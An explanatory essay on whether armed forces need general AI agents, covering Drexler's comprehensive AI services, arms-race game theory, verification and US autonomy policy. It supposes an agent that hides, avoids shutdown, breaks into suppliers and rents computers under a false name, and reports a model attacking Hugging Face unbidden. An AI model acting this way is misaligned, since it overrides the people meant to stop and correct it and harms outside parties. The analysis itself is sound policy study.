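# Military Demand for Autonomous AI and the States That Would Refuse Limits on AI Agents

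## AI services, general agents and holdout states

Some AI governance proposals would limit how much AI systems may do on their own. Their supporters welcome AI that performs a bounded task on request, such as translating a document or designing a machine part. They want to forbid or cap AI that pursues open-ended goals over long periods with little human direction, because people could lose control of it. Armed forces have reasons to want this second kind of AI, since in war people cannot always communicate with their machines, and waiting for human approval can give the enemy time to act. The United States and China, two of the strongest military powers, also lead the world in AI. If either refuses a limit, the limit may fail no matter how many other countries sign it.

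An *AI service* is an AI system that performs a bounded task on request and then stops, with no lasting goals of its own. For example, an intelligence analyst might ask a program to rank four thousand satellite photographs of enemy ports by how likely each is to show a newly arrived warship. Ranking them well may require a great deal of knowledge about ships and harbors, but the program stops once it returns the list.

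A *general agent* is an AI system that pursues open-ended goals over long periods and across many kinds of task, choosing its own steps. For example, a commander might order one to keep an enemy's air-defense network disabled for a month. Enemy engineers will patch the vulnerability it used, move traffic to spare lines and bring in new equipment, so the agent will have to find other ways in. The order limits the operation to a month but leaves the methods open, and the agent may have to break into a supplier, write new software or rent computers under a false name. Staying hidden and avoiding shutdown also serve the order, because an agent shut down in the second week would fail to carry it out.

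*Corrigibility* means that an AI system lets the people responsible for it correct it, redirect it or shut it down. This matters little for the image-ranking program, which stops by itself. But the commander has to be sure that the agent in the enemy's network will stop if a ceasefire comes on day twelve.

Much of the public debate about military AI concerns weapons that pick their own targets rather than general agents. *Narrow weapon autonomy* is a weapon's ability to do one combat task, such as finding and striking a target, without an operator's input. A drone that loses its radio link and flies on to hit the tank it was tracking has narrow weapon autonomy. It is not a general agent, because it can do nothing else and its mission ends within minutes. A state could well want such drones and have no use for a general agent, or the reverse.

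### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a book-length technical report for Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, gives the fullest account of an AI future that runs on services. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that software doesn't have to persist, learn from its own experience and look after itself as an animal does, because developers can train it once, freeze it, copy it, and start it only when there is work. He thought that a picture behind much discussion of AI risk, spread above all by Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, borrowed too much from biology. In that picture, a single machine improves itself until it far outstrips human beings, then acts on the world as one agent with its own goals.

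Drexler's alternative, *comprehensive AI services* (CAIS), is a model in which many specialized services together supply superintelligent-level ability without one general agent. He defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2018 conference talk with the same title as his report, he adds that a service does its work in bounded time and with bounded resources. His favorite example is translation. A superb translation program would have knowledge of chemistry, history and human motives, perhaps better than any person's, and would use all of it to turn one string of text into another. Drexler sees no reason to call such a program an agent, although it would be superintelligent at its job.

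People count as generally intelligent because they can acquire abilities they lack, even though no person can already do everything. A collection of such tools could be generally intelligent in the same sense. Building a new AI system is itself a job made up of narrower ones, such as choosing a design, assembling training data, testing and upgrading. If AI can come to do any human task, it can come to do these. AI services can then include building new tools, and a client whose task no existing tool covers can order one.

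Drexler pictures the space of all tasks as a surface and the services as tiles on it. Existing services handle most requests. A request that falls in a gap between tiles goes to a slower, more resource-intensive service that trains a new system for it. If that fails, the request goes to research services that search for new designs and training methods. The gaps close over time. Better development services also build better development services, so AI development can improve itself without any single system rewriting itself. In the talk, Drexler said that comprehensiveness, the C in CAIS, serves the same function as generality, the G in AGI (artificial general intelligence).

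Drexler counts a self-driving car as an agent, since it plans and acts in the world, and he expects many agents with bounded jobs. He argues that development services could build a general agent as one product among others, but that they do not need one to become capable, and that it would offer no compelling value beyond what services already provide.

He tested the idea on war, an example he said he chose because it was hard. In it, an army wants tactics at machine speed and planning of superintelligent quality. The tactical systems would include agents, each with a bounded task. The planning services would give senior commanders a set of options, showing the trade-offs between damage to enemy forces, civilian deaths and international opinion. Commanders would choose among them, because strategy unfolds slowly enough to let them and because they would not want to give up their power. The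 month-long attack on an air-defense network does not fit this scheme well, because it moves too fast for a commander to choose at every turn and is too long and varied for an ordinary tactical job.

CAIS is partly a description of how AI developers already worked in 2019 and partly advice to keep working that way. It does not promise safety, because services that can build almost anything can also build a dangerous general agent, and would make building one easier. Drexler expected such agents to arrive "unless actively prevented", and he saw no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents. He also worried that interacting services might begin to behave like an agent without anyone planning it, and that people might deliberately release a system with orders to make as much money as it can. An *agent restriction*, a national or international rule that forbids or limits building or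 running general agents, would be one form of active prevention.

Drexler had expected many specialized systems, each with its own skill, but large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, soon proved able to translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. After OpenAI released GPT-4, he judged that his framework still fitted well, because developers and users adapt the general model to focused roles through further training and instructions. He conceded that language models suggested general agents were closer than he had thought, and that they weakened his argument that combining so many abilities in one system would be needlessly complicated. He also conceded that a model with no goals of its own could act as a system that plans world conquest if someone prompted it to. He still saw little value in general agents and still thought it likely that someone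 would build them.

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler treats the "agentic" products available by early 2026 as support for his view, since they organize work on tasks and do not pursue goals of their own. He also argues that corrigibility is not a problem when plans include plans for revising plans. That may be true of a well-run engineering project, but it is less clear that it holds for a machine behind enemy lines. War is an obvious candidate for a situation in which people would want agents even with powerful services available. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a reader's guide to his work, lists such situations among the topics he says little about.

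### Defenders, rogue actors and holdouts

A *services-based defense* would use powerful AI services for detection, cybersecurity, planning and physical protection to defeat any rogue general agents that appear despite restrictions. Defenders would use some services to devise attacks and others to find countermeasures, put protective systems in place in advance, and watch for anyone acquiring the means to do harm. A rogue agent would then face opponents with comparable skill and far more computers, sensors and machines, which is why Drexler thinks that even a hostile superintelligent agent would not necessarily take over. The defense works if general agents are few and short of resources, which an agent restriction could bring about, or if the defenders are strong enough that a larger number does not matter. Drexler's outline also assumes that nobody opposes the preparation.

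A *rogue actor* is a non-state group, company, individual or escaped AI system that breaks the rules without a great power's protection. Governments can use police, courts and, as a last resort, force against it. A *holdout state* is a state that refuses an agent restriction, or accepts it only with a military exemption. The exemption matters as much as outright refusal because rivals worry most about general agents in a state's armed forces.

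The size of the holdout states matters more than their number. Twenty small countries outside a restriction would be a danger, since a general agent could escape from any of them, but the members could outspend and pressure them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would bar more capable general AI and permit narrow systems. For states that stay out, it provides for export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, backed by diplomacy and economic sanctions. These measures can work on a country that buys its chips abroad, but they have much less effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips, or on China, which is building its own chip industry.

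A large holdout also changes what the members are willing to do. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when the parties to such an agreement would want to leave it. His agreement caps the computing power used to train an AI model rather than restricting agents, but the reasoning carries over. He assumes that China and all the NATO countries have signed and that only much weaker states remain outside. Even so, he wants members to be able to withdraw in case an outsider obtains enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit and roughly catches up. He recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a leading data center has taken, so that members have time to stay ahead.

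If the United States or China refused the rule, it would start level with its rival or not far behind, since Finke uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The event that Finke treats as an emergency would already be close when the other states signed. A government facing such a rival would hesitate to give up general agents for its own forces, and its allies would probably hesitate too. The rival would see this and have one more reason to stay out. A single refusal by either country can therefore lead states that were ready to accept the rule to reject it, which refusals by twenty small states would probably not do.

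The argument's weak point is the assumption that general agents are worth having in a war. If they prove unreliable, or if AI services can do the same work, a power that builds them would gain little advantage over rivals that don't.

### General agents in late 2026

When Drexler published his report, a restriction on agents would have applied largely to systems that nobody had yet built, but such systems are now in use. JetBrains (2026), a company that makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers and found that, as of May to July 2026, 90% used AI coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, covered organizations of every kind. Among respondents at organizations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% reported scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year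 earlier, while the share at smaller organizations stayed at 22%. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the number of individual users of the company's Codex agent who are not developers rose 137-fold after August 2025.

Few of these systems are general agents in the strict sense. A coding agent that spends an afternoon repairing a program and then reports back is closer to what Drexler calls a service. But much of the difference between such a service and a general agent lies in how the system is set up: how long it may run, which accounts and tools it can use, and whether its task has an end. An early restriction might have kept general agents from appearing at all, but one imposed now would have to remove or cap systems that already exist, that firms pay for and that armies can buy or copy.

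How much a rule limiting general agents could achieve depends on whether armed forces want such agents or could get what they need from AI services and narrow weapon autonomy. It also depends on whether the major powers would accept the rule and, if one refuses, whether a services-based defense could still hold against the agents it supplies and protects.

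## The view that military need will keep major powers out of any limit on agents

Some strategists expect the United States and China to refuse any restriction on agents, because their armed forces want the abilities it would forbid. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make this argument against a moratorium under which the major powers would halt their AI programs once a model showed a dangerous ability, such as hacking or operating on its own. Militaries, they write, "desire precisely these hazardous capabilities", so neither power could expect the other to stop. Each would suspect the other of working in secret and carry on. They do believe that a state might hold back from racing for AI dominance for fear that its rivals would sabotage its data centers.

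Charles Ferguson, a technology investor and documentary director, makes a broader argument in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026). He expects AI to plan and manage battles and eventually whole wars, which would be work for a general agent. He thinks neither the United States nor China will accept limits on the race toward artificial general intelligence while Russia, India, North Korea, Israel and several companies are also competing. He holds stakes in Nvidia and many AI startups, which such limits would hurt.

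Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions are bad but faster. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, repeated the question in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025. He calls the danger an arms race in speed, in which officers who want a person to approve each decision may still give that up if a faster enemy is beating them, much as stock traders had to automate once their competitors did. Scharre thinks a total ban on autonomous weapons is unrealistic, though he expects the shift to machine-speed war to take decades.

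Military demand for autonomous AI comes from the need for speed and from the amount of information that modern forces collect. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads US Army Cyber Command, summarized both as "Speed wins, scale decides" at a 2026 exercise, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*.

### Speed

Scharre points out that warships have carried air defenses with an automatic mode since at least the 1980s. The crew switches it on when missiles may arrive faster than people can react, and the system then finds and shoots at them by itself.

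Defense against intercontinental nuclear missiles leaves even less room for a human decision. Defenders would like to hit such a missile in its *boost phase*, the first few minutes of flight, while its engines are still burning and before it releases its warhead. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) works out the timing for North Korean missiles. Sensors would detect the launch of a solid-fuel Hwasong-18 after about 30 seconds. About 15 seconds later they would have a firing solution, the calculation that tells an interceptor where to fly. To protect the whole continental United States, the interceptor would have to strike no later than 145 seconds after launch. That leaves 100 seconds, which the interceptor needs to fly in from wherever its ship or drone can safely wait.

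If a commander took 30 seconds to approve the shot, the interceptor would lose about 135 kilometers of reach. In the physicists' model, an interceptor fired instantly could protect Los Angeles from one very small area off the North Korean coast, and only if North Korea's own defenses reached no more than 100 kilometers out to sea. A 30-second delay eliminates that area. No such area exists for Boston even if the interceptor is fired instantly, so automating the decision would not make a defense possible there. The Hwasong-15, an older liquid-fuel missile, burns longer, so on some routes a person would have a little time to decide.

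Interceptors in orbit face the same problem. Frederick Lamb, the physicist who chaired the study group, examined the US plan for a space-based shield in *The "Golden Dome"* (Lamb, 2026). A missile from the nearest Russian base would need to boost for only 150 seconds to reach Seattle. The shield could not fire in the first 45 seconds and would usually need at least 30 more to confirm that the rocket was attacking, so half of the boost time would be gone before the first shot. Even with such a short assessment, stopping one missile would take 4,000 interceptors, and stopping ten would take 40,000. A longer assessment would require more. Lamb also warns that deciding so quickly makes the system more likely to fire by mistake.

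Missile interceptors are autonomous only within a narrow task, so a state could sign a limit on agents and still keep its interceptors. Missile defense shows that human approval can be too slow, but not that an army needs a general agent. Cyber defense comes closer to showing that need, because the work is continuous and opponents change their methods.

Security firms measure "breakout time", the interval between an intruder's first access to a network and the intruder's move to a second machine. The security firm CrowdStrike (2026) found that criminals took 29 minutes on average in 2025 and that the fastest took 27 seconds. Suppose an alarm sounds two minutes after a break-in, an analyst spends ten minutes ruling out a false alarm, and an officer spends twenty more deciding whether to cut off a server that other units depend on. The defenders would act after 32 minutes. An intruder moving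 at the average speed would already have reached a second machine by then, and the fastest would have done so before the alarm sounded.

The problem gets worse when many attacks come at once. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* reported that earlier in 2026, fifteen technology companies helped the Pentagon run an exercise simulating an attack by thousands of autonomous programs at the same time. If 2,000 attacks each needed five minutes of one person's attention, the defenders would have about 167 hours of work. The Army has therefore asked companies for agents that read its sensor feeds and respond on their own. Wayne Sok, who manages products for the Army's cyber defenders, said that the defenders now respond "at the human speed" and need to respond "at the machine speed".

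The Army's request is still modest. The agents would have seven kinds of command, from temporary firewall blocks to repairing vulnerabilities, and their administrators would have an undo function and a master kill switch. A set of AI services that start afresh at each alarm could do much of this. The case for a general agent is stronger on offense, where the attacker has to stay inside an enemy's network while the enemy tries to remove it. The Army wants to use autonomous agents there too, according to documents that Biddle (2026) obtained for *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*.

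### More data than analysts can read

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) interprets satellite and aerial images. Its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said in MeriTalk (2025) that its software was producing millions of detections a day, such as possible ships, trucks or missile launchers. At one detection per minute, checking a million would take more than 2,000 analysts a full eight-hour shift. NGA (2026) reports a workforce of just over 15,000 across more than 200 sites, and many of them do other jobs. Its current director, Bredenkamp (2026), told Congress that the volume of incoming data will more than triple by fiscal year 2032, and called AI tools for processing it a national security imperative.

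Armed forces already have evidence that such tools save labor and time. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence feeds and helps choose targets, to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Whitworth told a conference that one targeting cell had cut its time from hours to minutes in an exercise, and that Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 good decisions about targets in an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported. In a cell of 20 people, each person would have 72 seconds to choose or dismiss a target. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that the US campaign against Iran hit 1,000 targets on its first day in 2026, about one every 86 seconds.

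Planning has sped up as well. US forces have long planned each day's air sorties over a 72-hour cycle, which CSET thinks AI could let them rethink. In a US Air Force experiment described by Breaking Defense (2025), human staff drew up three plans for a set of strikes in about 16 minutes, while AI tools drew up ten in about eight seconds, though some of the AI plans would not have worked. According to the Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the best AI system in a later round produced plans in under a minute, and 97% were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. The service that ran these exercises wants the tools, and a plan that passes review in an exercise may still fail against a real enemy.

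Sorting detections and drafting plans are AI services, which a restriction on agents would not affect. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign against Iran, said that AI can do in seconds work that once took hours or days, and that people will always make the final decision to shoot.

The pessimists doubt that the last part will hold. Once a plan takes eight seconds to write, the slowest step is an officer reading it, and an enemy who skips that step gains time. Hendrycks et al. expect commanders to lose control through a series of small, sensible decisions that each save time, until an army that paused for human approval would be outmatched. A chain of services that runs without pausing for a human could become the unplanned agent that Drexler worried about.

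At Army Cyber Command, a governance board already decides case by case which AI agents may work without supervision, after military staff have watched them do routine tasks. The command gives each agent the work role of a human specialist, and one agent did in two days what took an analytics officer six months, as Eubank told Ceder (2026) in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*. In October 2026 a person was still checking all of the agents' work.

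### The security dilemma

A *security dilemma* arises when the measures one state takes to protect itself look like a threat to another state, which then arms too, even if neither wants war. Hendrycks and his co-authors attribute the competition over AI to the insecurity of states that have no higher authority to protect them from one another, rather than to a desire for dominance.

Missile defense has produced one such spiral. According to the American Physical Society, American defenses give Russia and China reasons to build more missiles and new kinds of weapon, in case those defenses ever work. General agents would be even harder for rivals to see as purely defensive. Eubank's command uses AI to defend and attack networks, and some of its agents run mock attacks on the Army's own systems to find weaknesses. An agent good at that could also find weaknesses in a rival's systems, especially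 if both sides use the same commercial software.

The logic can be modeled as a game in which two rival states each choose whether to restrain themselves or to deploy general agents in their armed forces. With illustrative numbers, each state gets 3 if both restrain. If both deploy, each gets 1, because both have paid for the agents and neither has gained an advantage. If only one deploys, it gets 4, and the other falls behind and gets −2. Let *L* be the expected loss from accidents, such as an agent attacking the wrong network or ignoring an order to stop, and subtract it from the payoff of any state that deploys. One state's payoffs are then as follows, and its rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

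| | Rival restrains | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 3 | −2 |
| **State deploys** | 4 − *L* | 1 − *L* |

If accidents do no harm, each state does better by deploying whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of −2 if the rival deploys. Both states therefore deploy and get 1, although each would get 3 if neither deployed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

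When *L* is below 1, deploying is still a state's best choice whatever its rival does. At 0.5, for example, deploying gives 3.5 against a rival that restrains and 0.5 against one that deploys, while restraint gives 3 and −2. When *L* is between 1 and 3, a state's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. At 2, it should restrain if it expects restraint (3 rather than 2) and deploy if it expects deployment (−1 rather than −2). When *L* is above 3, restraint is best whatever the rival does. At 4, restraining against a rival that deploys gives −2, but deploying gives −3.

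In the middle range, how much a state must trust its rival before restraining depends on *L*. If *p* is the probability it gives to its rival's restraint, restraining has the better average payoff when *p* is greater than (3 − *L*)/2. The state therefore has to be more than 75% sure of its rival's restraint if *L* is 1.5, more than 50% sure if *L* is 2, and more than 25% sure if *L* is 2.5. Without that trust both states deploy, and when *L* is 2 each ends up with −1. Both are then worse off than if nobody had built the agents, but neither can do better by stopping alone.

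Those who expect the major powers to refuse a limit place them in the lowest range, below 1. They think either that accidents will be rare and minor, or that leaders will give accidents less weight because they fear losing a war more. They can also point out that an accident may harm states other than the one that caused it. If an agent that escaped from one side harmed both equally, the thresholds would not change, because a state that holds back cannot remove the danger its rival creates, but the outcome in which both deploy would be worse.

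### Software leaves no silo to photograph

In the middle range the rule survives only if *p* is high, and *p* depends largely on how well each state can observe the other. The United States and the Soviet Union badly wanted missile defenses, but under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 they kept them small to avoid the spiral described above. Each could check the other's compliance by satellite, because launchers and large radars are hard to hide. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002, so even a limit that both sides can verify may end when one of them changes its mind.

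General agents have no comparable feature that an outsider could observe. The same servers can translate documents in the morning and run an agent inside a foreign network at night, and the building looks the same from above. Scharre notes that a government can compare its aircraft and tanks with a rival's but has no good way, short of fighting, to learn whose algorithms are better. Ferguson considers reliable verification nearly impossible because a state can hide or falsify software and training data. He adds that inspections would be dangerous, because an inspector who learned enough about a rival's military AI to certify it would also know how to attack it.

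Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give a more careful version of this argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers that the research organization RAND published with the University of Pennsylvania. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear weapons need specialized plants that inspectors can tell apart from civilian industry, but military and civilian AI are often the same thing. To verify a limit, a state would have to look deep into its rival's military and economy, and few governments would allow that.

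The argument is weaker against a rule on building the largest models. Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves say that satellites could easily spot a national project to build superintelligence. Large data centers need land, power and many chips, which gives inspectors something to count. But an agent restriction would also have to cover running general agents, including those built on existing models, and the pessimists' objection holds for that part of the rule.

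### Control and the fear of losing

Critics of the arms-race view think *L* is high mainly because a weapon that its owner cannot control is no advantage. US Patriot batteries, which can fire automatically, shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. An agent that kept fighting after a ceasefire, or that the enemy had cut off from its commanders by jamming, could do more damage than a missile battery. On this reasoning, military leaders would rather do without a general agent than risk one that attacks their own side or starts a war nobody ordered.

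American officers seem to take the danger seriously. Eubank told a conference in August 2026 that his command had "not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf", according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*, although 17 of its agent teams were already searching the military's network every day. The Trump administration's 2026 memo on AI in national security requires such systems to be reliable, controllable and steerable to the commander's intent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. But precautions like these reduce *L* without giving up the agents, so a state that trusts its own kill switch has less reason to sign a rule against them.

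Pessimists reply that leaders fear losing more than they fear accidents. Hendrycks et al. recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and think that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control rather than fall behind. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who would tolerate no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere. In January the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy that gives the pessimists some support. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that an AI does not reliably do what its users intend.

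This is a prediction of what leaders will do, not a defense of it. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that competition itself makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. If he is right, the true *L* rises just as leaders persuade themselves that it is lower. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so a false belief that general agents win wars could be enough to sink an agreement. It is harder to tell how firmly leaders believe this. Scharre cites an estimate, already a few years old when he spoke, that AI took about 1% of the US defense budget, and he says that this is not an arms race or even a priority.

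Accidents may not persuade major powers to limit agents either, though critics hope they will. In 2026 an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no one intended it to. Sok, the Army product manager, called the incident a reality check and asked companies to ensure that the Army's own agents would not create new openings for an enemy. He also asked his audience to imagine what an adversary could do on purpose, and said the Army was trying to get ahead of that.

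## The view that armed forces want predictable tools and could accept limits

An officer could also draw the opposite lesson from the Hugging Face incident. A machine that attacks a company nobody told it to attack is a poor weapon, however skilled. On this view, armed forces want AI that does particular jobs very well and will avoid systems whose behavior they cannot predict, so a rule against general agents would take away little that they value.

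### Which military jobs need open-ended goals

Drexler argued that general agents offer no compelling value over services because buyers value AI for what it can do, from driving a car to "disarming an opponent". He saw military competition as one of the powerful forces driving AI, but he did not think it called for systems with open-ended, self-directed goals. An army would care how good and reliable each service was, and how much time, money and effort it took to get one.

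A list of the jobs that a commander needs done mostly supports him.

| Job | As a bounded task | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Find the enemy | Rank a day's images or intercepted signals | Decide where to look next |
| Plan an operation | Draft several plans and show the trade-offs | Choose one |
| Strike | Fly to an area and hit an assigned target | Assign the target |
| Defend a ship or base | Shoot down incoming missiles while the automatic mode is on | Switch the mode on and off |
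| Defend a network | Respond to one alarm, then start afresh | Set rules for cutting off machines |
| Supply the force | Route a week's fuel and ammunition | Set priorities |
| Patrol out of radio contact | Search a fixed area until a fixed date | Write orders that cover surprises |
| Stay inside an enemy's network | Find one new way in | Approve each move |

The first six jobs don't require a system with lasting goals. The patrol doesn't either if its orders set an area and an end date, although nobody can write orders for every surprise. The last job is the hardest to do without such a system.

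In the month-long attack on an air-defense network, one program could look for ways in, another could draft the next move, an officer could approve it, and a third program could carry it out, with a log to pass on their findings. If the operation needed 200 moves a day and each approval took five minutes, approvals would take about 17 hours a day, which three officers working in shifts could cover. Delay is the greater problem, because every move would wait at least five minutes, and enemy software that detects an intruder in seconds could lock it out in that time.

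Drexler's answer was that people can approve a strategy slowly and let machines carry it out quickly, as American officials have spent decades revising a nuclear strategy that allows for a swift counterstrike. A commander could likewise authorize whole classes of moves in advance, such as breaking in again through any military supplier, while forbidding others. But each advance authorization removes a pause for human approval, and those pauses keep the chain a set of services. Once enough of them are gone, a planning program chooses its own steps for a month, and the chain has become a general agent even though every part is a bounded tool.

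Drexler thought developers could keep coupled services from behaving like an agent more easily than they could control a machine that rewrites itself, because they can test stable parts separately and have independent systems check one another's work. That is plausible, but his claim is narrow, because he was arguing against self-modifying agents and counted stable agents with bounded jobs as services. An army could accept his argument and still want the month-long chain, so it would have to give up more than he suggests under a rule that covered such chains.

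### Answering for a weapon

The way armed forces assign responsibility also supports this view. Under the law of war, commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. A machine cannot stand trial, so people must answer for what it does. A Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for using any AI tool lawfully. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security also calls for clear lines of accountability, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

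An officer who may have to explain an attack wants to know beforehand which attacks a system could make. Rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when and against whom they may use force, also depend on knowing this. A commander can forbid a pilot from crossing a border, but such an order is much harder to write for an agent that might route its attack through rented computers in a dozen neutral countries.

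Testing is an even stronger reason to prefer bounded systems. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses, testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. A program that ranks images could complete them overnight, but an agent whose mission lasts a month would take 250 years. Testers could run copies side by side, but they would then need 3,000 practice networks, each with defenders who react as a real enemy would.

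In *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026), Sean Courtney, a US Navy engineering officer, describes the *assurance case*, a method that Pentagon testers have begun to use. Developers make a structured argument, backed by test evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for a specific range of situations. Courtney also shows how little agreement there is on what counts as enough evidence. If the Air Force certifies a program that predicts engine failures, the Navy need not even read the results before it tests the same program for ships. Both services could at least say what that program is for, but developers of a general agent would struggle to name the range of situations, since the agent is useful because it can handle situations they did not foresee.

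The US military's testing and approval practices are under pressure. According to Courtney, approval to run new software on a military network usually takes three to six months or longer, but in his January strategy Hegseth asks for the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. He also set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Much of the testing regime is department policy, which the board could waive, so the people who want predictable tools may lose the argument within the department.

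### Directive 3000.09

The US military has written its preference for predictable weapons into a formal procedure. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose its own targets and attack them after someone has switched it on. The department first issued the policy in 2012. Under the 2023 text, a new weapon goes through these steps:

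1. Officials check whether the directive covers the system. It does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines or anything that is not a weapon.
2. They check whether the weapon is exempt from senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons, which strike only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against incoming missiles and similar threats, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.
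3. Any other autonomous weapon needs three approvals before formal development: from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They verify that the design leaves commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.
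4. Testers try the weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for behavior that nobody anticipated.
5. Before the weapon enters service it needs three approvals again, with the under secretary for acquisition taking the place of the research chief. The reviewers check the test results, the training and the final legal review. They also check that crews can understand the controls and switch functions off, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves.
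6. If the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially, the reviews start again.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need.

One condition that matters especially for general agents is that a weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intends, or else stop or ask an operator before continuing. This is close to Drexler's definition of a service as work done in bounded time with bounded resources. The directive also requires that AI in weapons have "explicit, well-defined uses". The United States adopted these conditions for its own reasons, without a treaty, which is the best evidence that a major power could accept such limits.

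However, the agent in the enemy's air-defense network would never reach the first review, because the directive excludes cyber capabilities. Software that only plans operations may also escape review. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this leaves out the stage where lethal decisions are increasingly made. Software that fuses sensor data, picks targets and assigns drones to them fits the directive's definition, even if each drone only obeys orders. CSIS wants the definition to cover any such software. This would bring chains of services under review, at least when they end in a strike.

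The directive is also looser than officials sometimes suggest. The official quoted by NOTUS described it as keeping a human operator in the loop, but the text asks for "appropriate" judgment and lets a weapon choose its own targets once reviewers approve it. Scharre told Rodriguez that senior officers strongly believe in keeping humans in the loop, but that this is not official policy. Outsiders cannot judge how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the reviews after the 2023 update.

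As of March 2026, the Pentagon's rules had last been updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On June 5, Trump ordered the Pentagon to issue a new version within 90 days and review it every year after that. On July 24, Just Security, a law and policy website, described the update as still pending and argued for tighter definitions without a complete rewrite. Annual reviews could make the rules stricter or looser, so other governments could not count on them staying the same.

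Some members of Congress want firmer rules. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep lethal force under human authority, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). But the sponsors of the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a proposed bill on planning and oversight, want autonomy to be supervised and show no wish to give it up. Their bill would make it Pentagon policy to use autonomy and AI as much as practicable.

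### A contest over adoption

Scharre told Rodriguez that AI makes up 1% of the US defense budget, and that the United States and China are really competing over which military can learn to use the technology well. Having the first or best tank mattered less than working out how to use tanks, which the cavalry was slow to do. Armed forces tend to be conservative about such changes because they cannot be sure what works until they fight.

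If he is right, refusing general agents might hurt a state less than the pessimists suppose. A military that had trained its people to use AI services well could compete with a rival that had agents but used them badly. In the game described earlier, a state that restrains itself while its rival deploys gets −2. If good use of services raised that to 0, accident losses of a little more than 1, instead of more than 3, would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did.

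Scharre doesn't draw this conclusion himself. He thinks battlefield results will determine how militaries change, so their conservatism may last only until an enemy's agents win a battle. Russia may provide an early test. According to CSIS, nobody has yet fielded a drone that does everything from navigating to choosing targets on its own, but Russia has come closest, and it learns from each engagement.

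His budget figure also predates a surge in spending. CSIS reports that the Pentagon set up its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million and requested roughly $54 billion for it for fiscal year 2027. That would be 3.6% of even a $1.5 trillion defense budget. Congress may not appropriate the full amount, and the group buys drones as well as software, so the AI share could be much smaller. Still, it has become harder to say that autonomy is not a priority. The adoption argument holds up better. The same analysis describes the American services each building their own version of one targeting network, and more money could easily make that problem worse.

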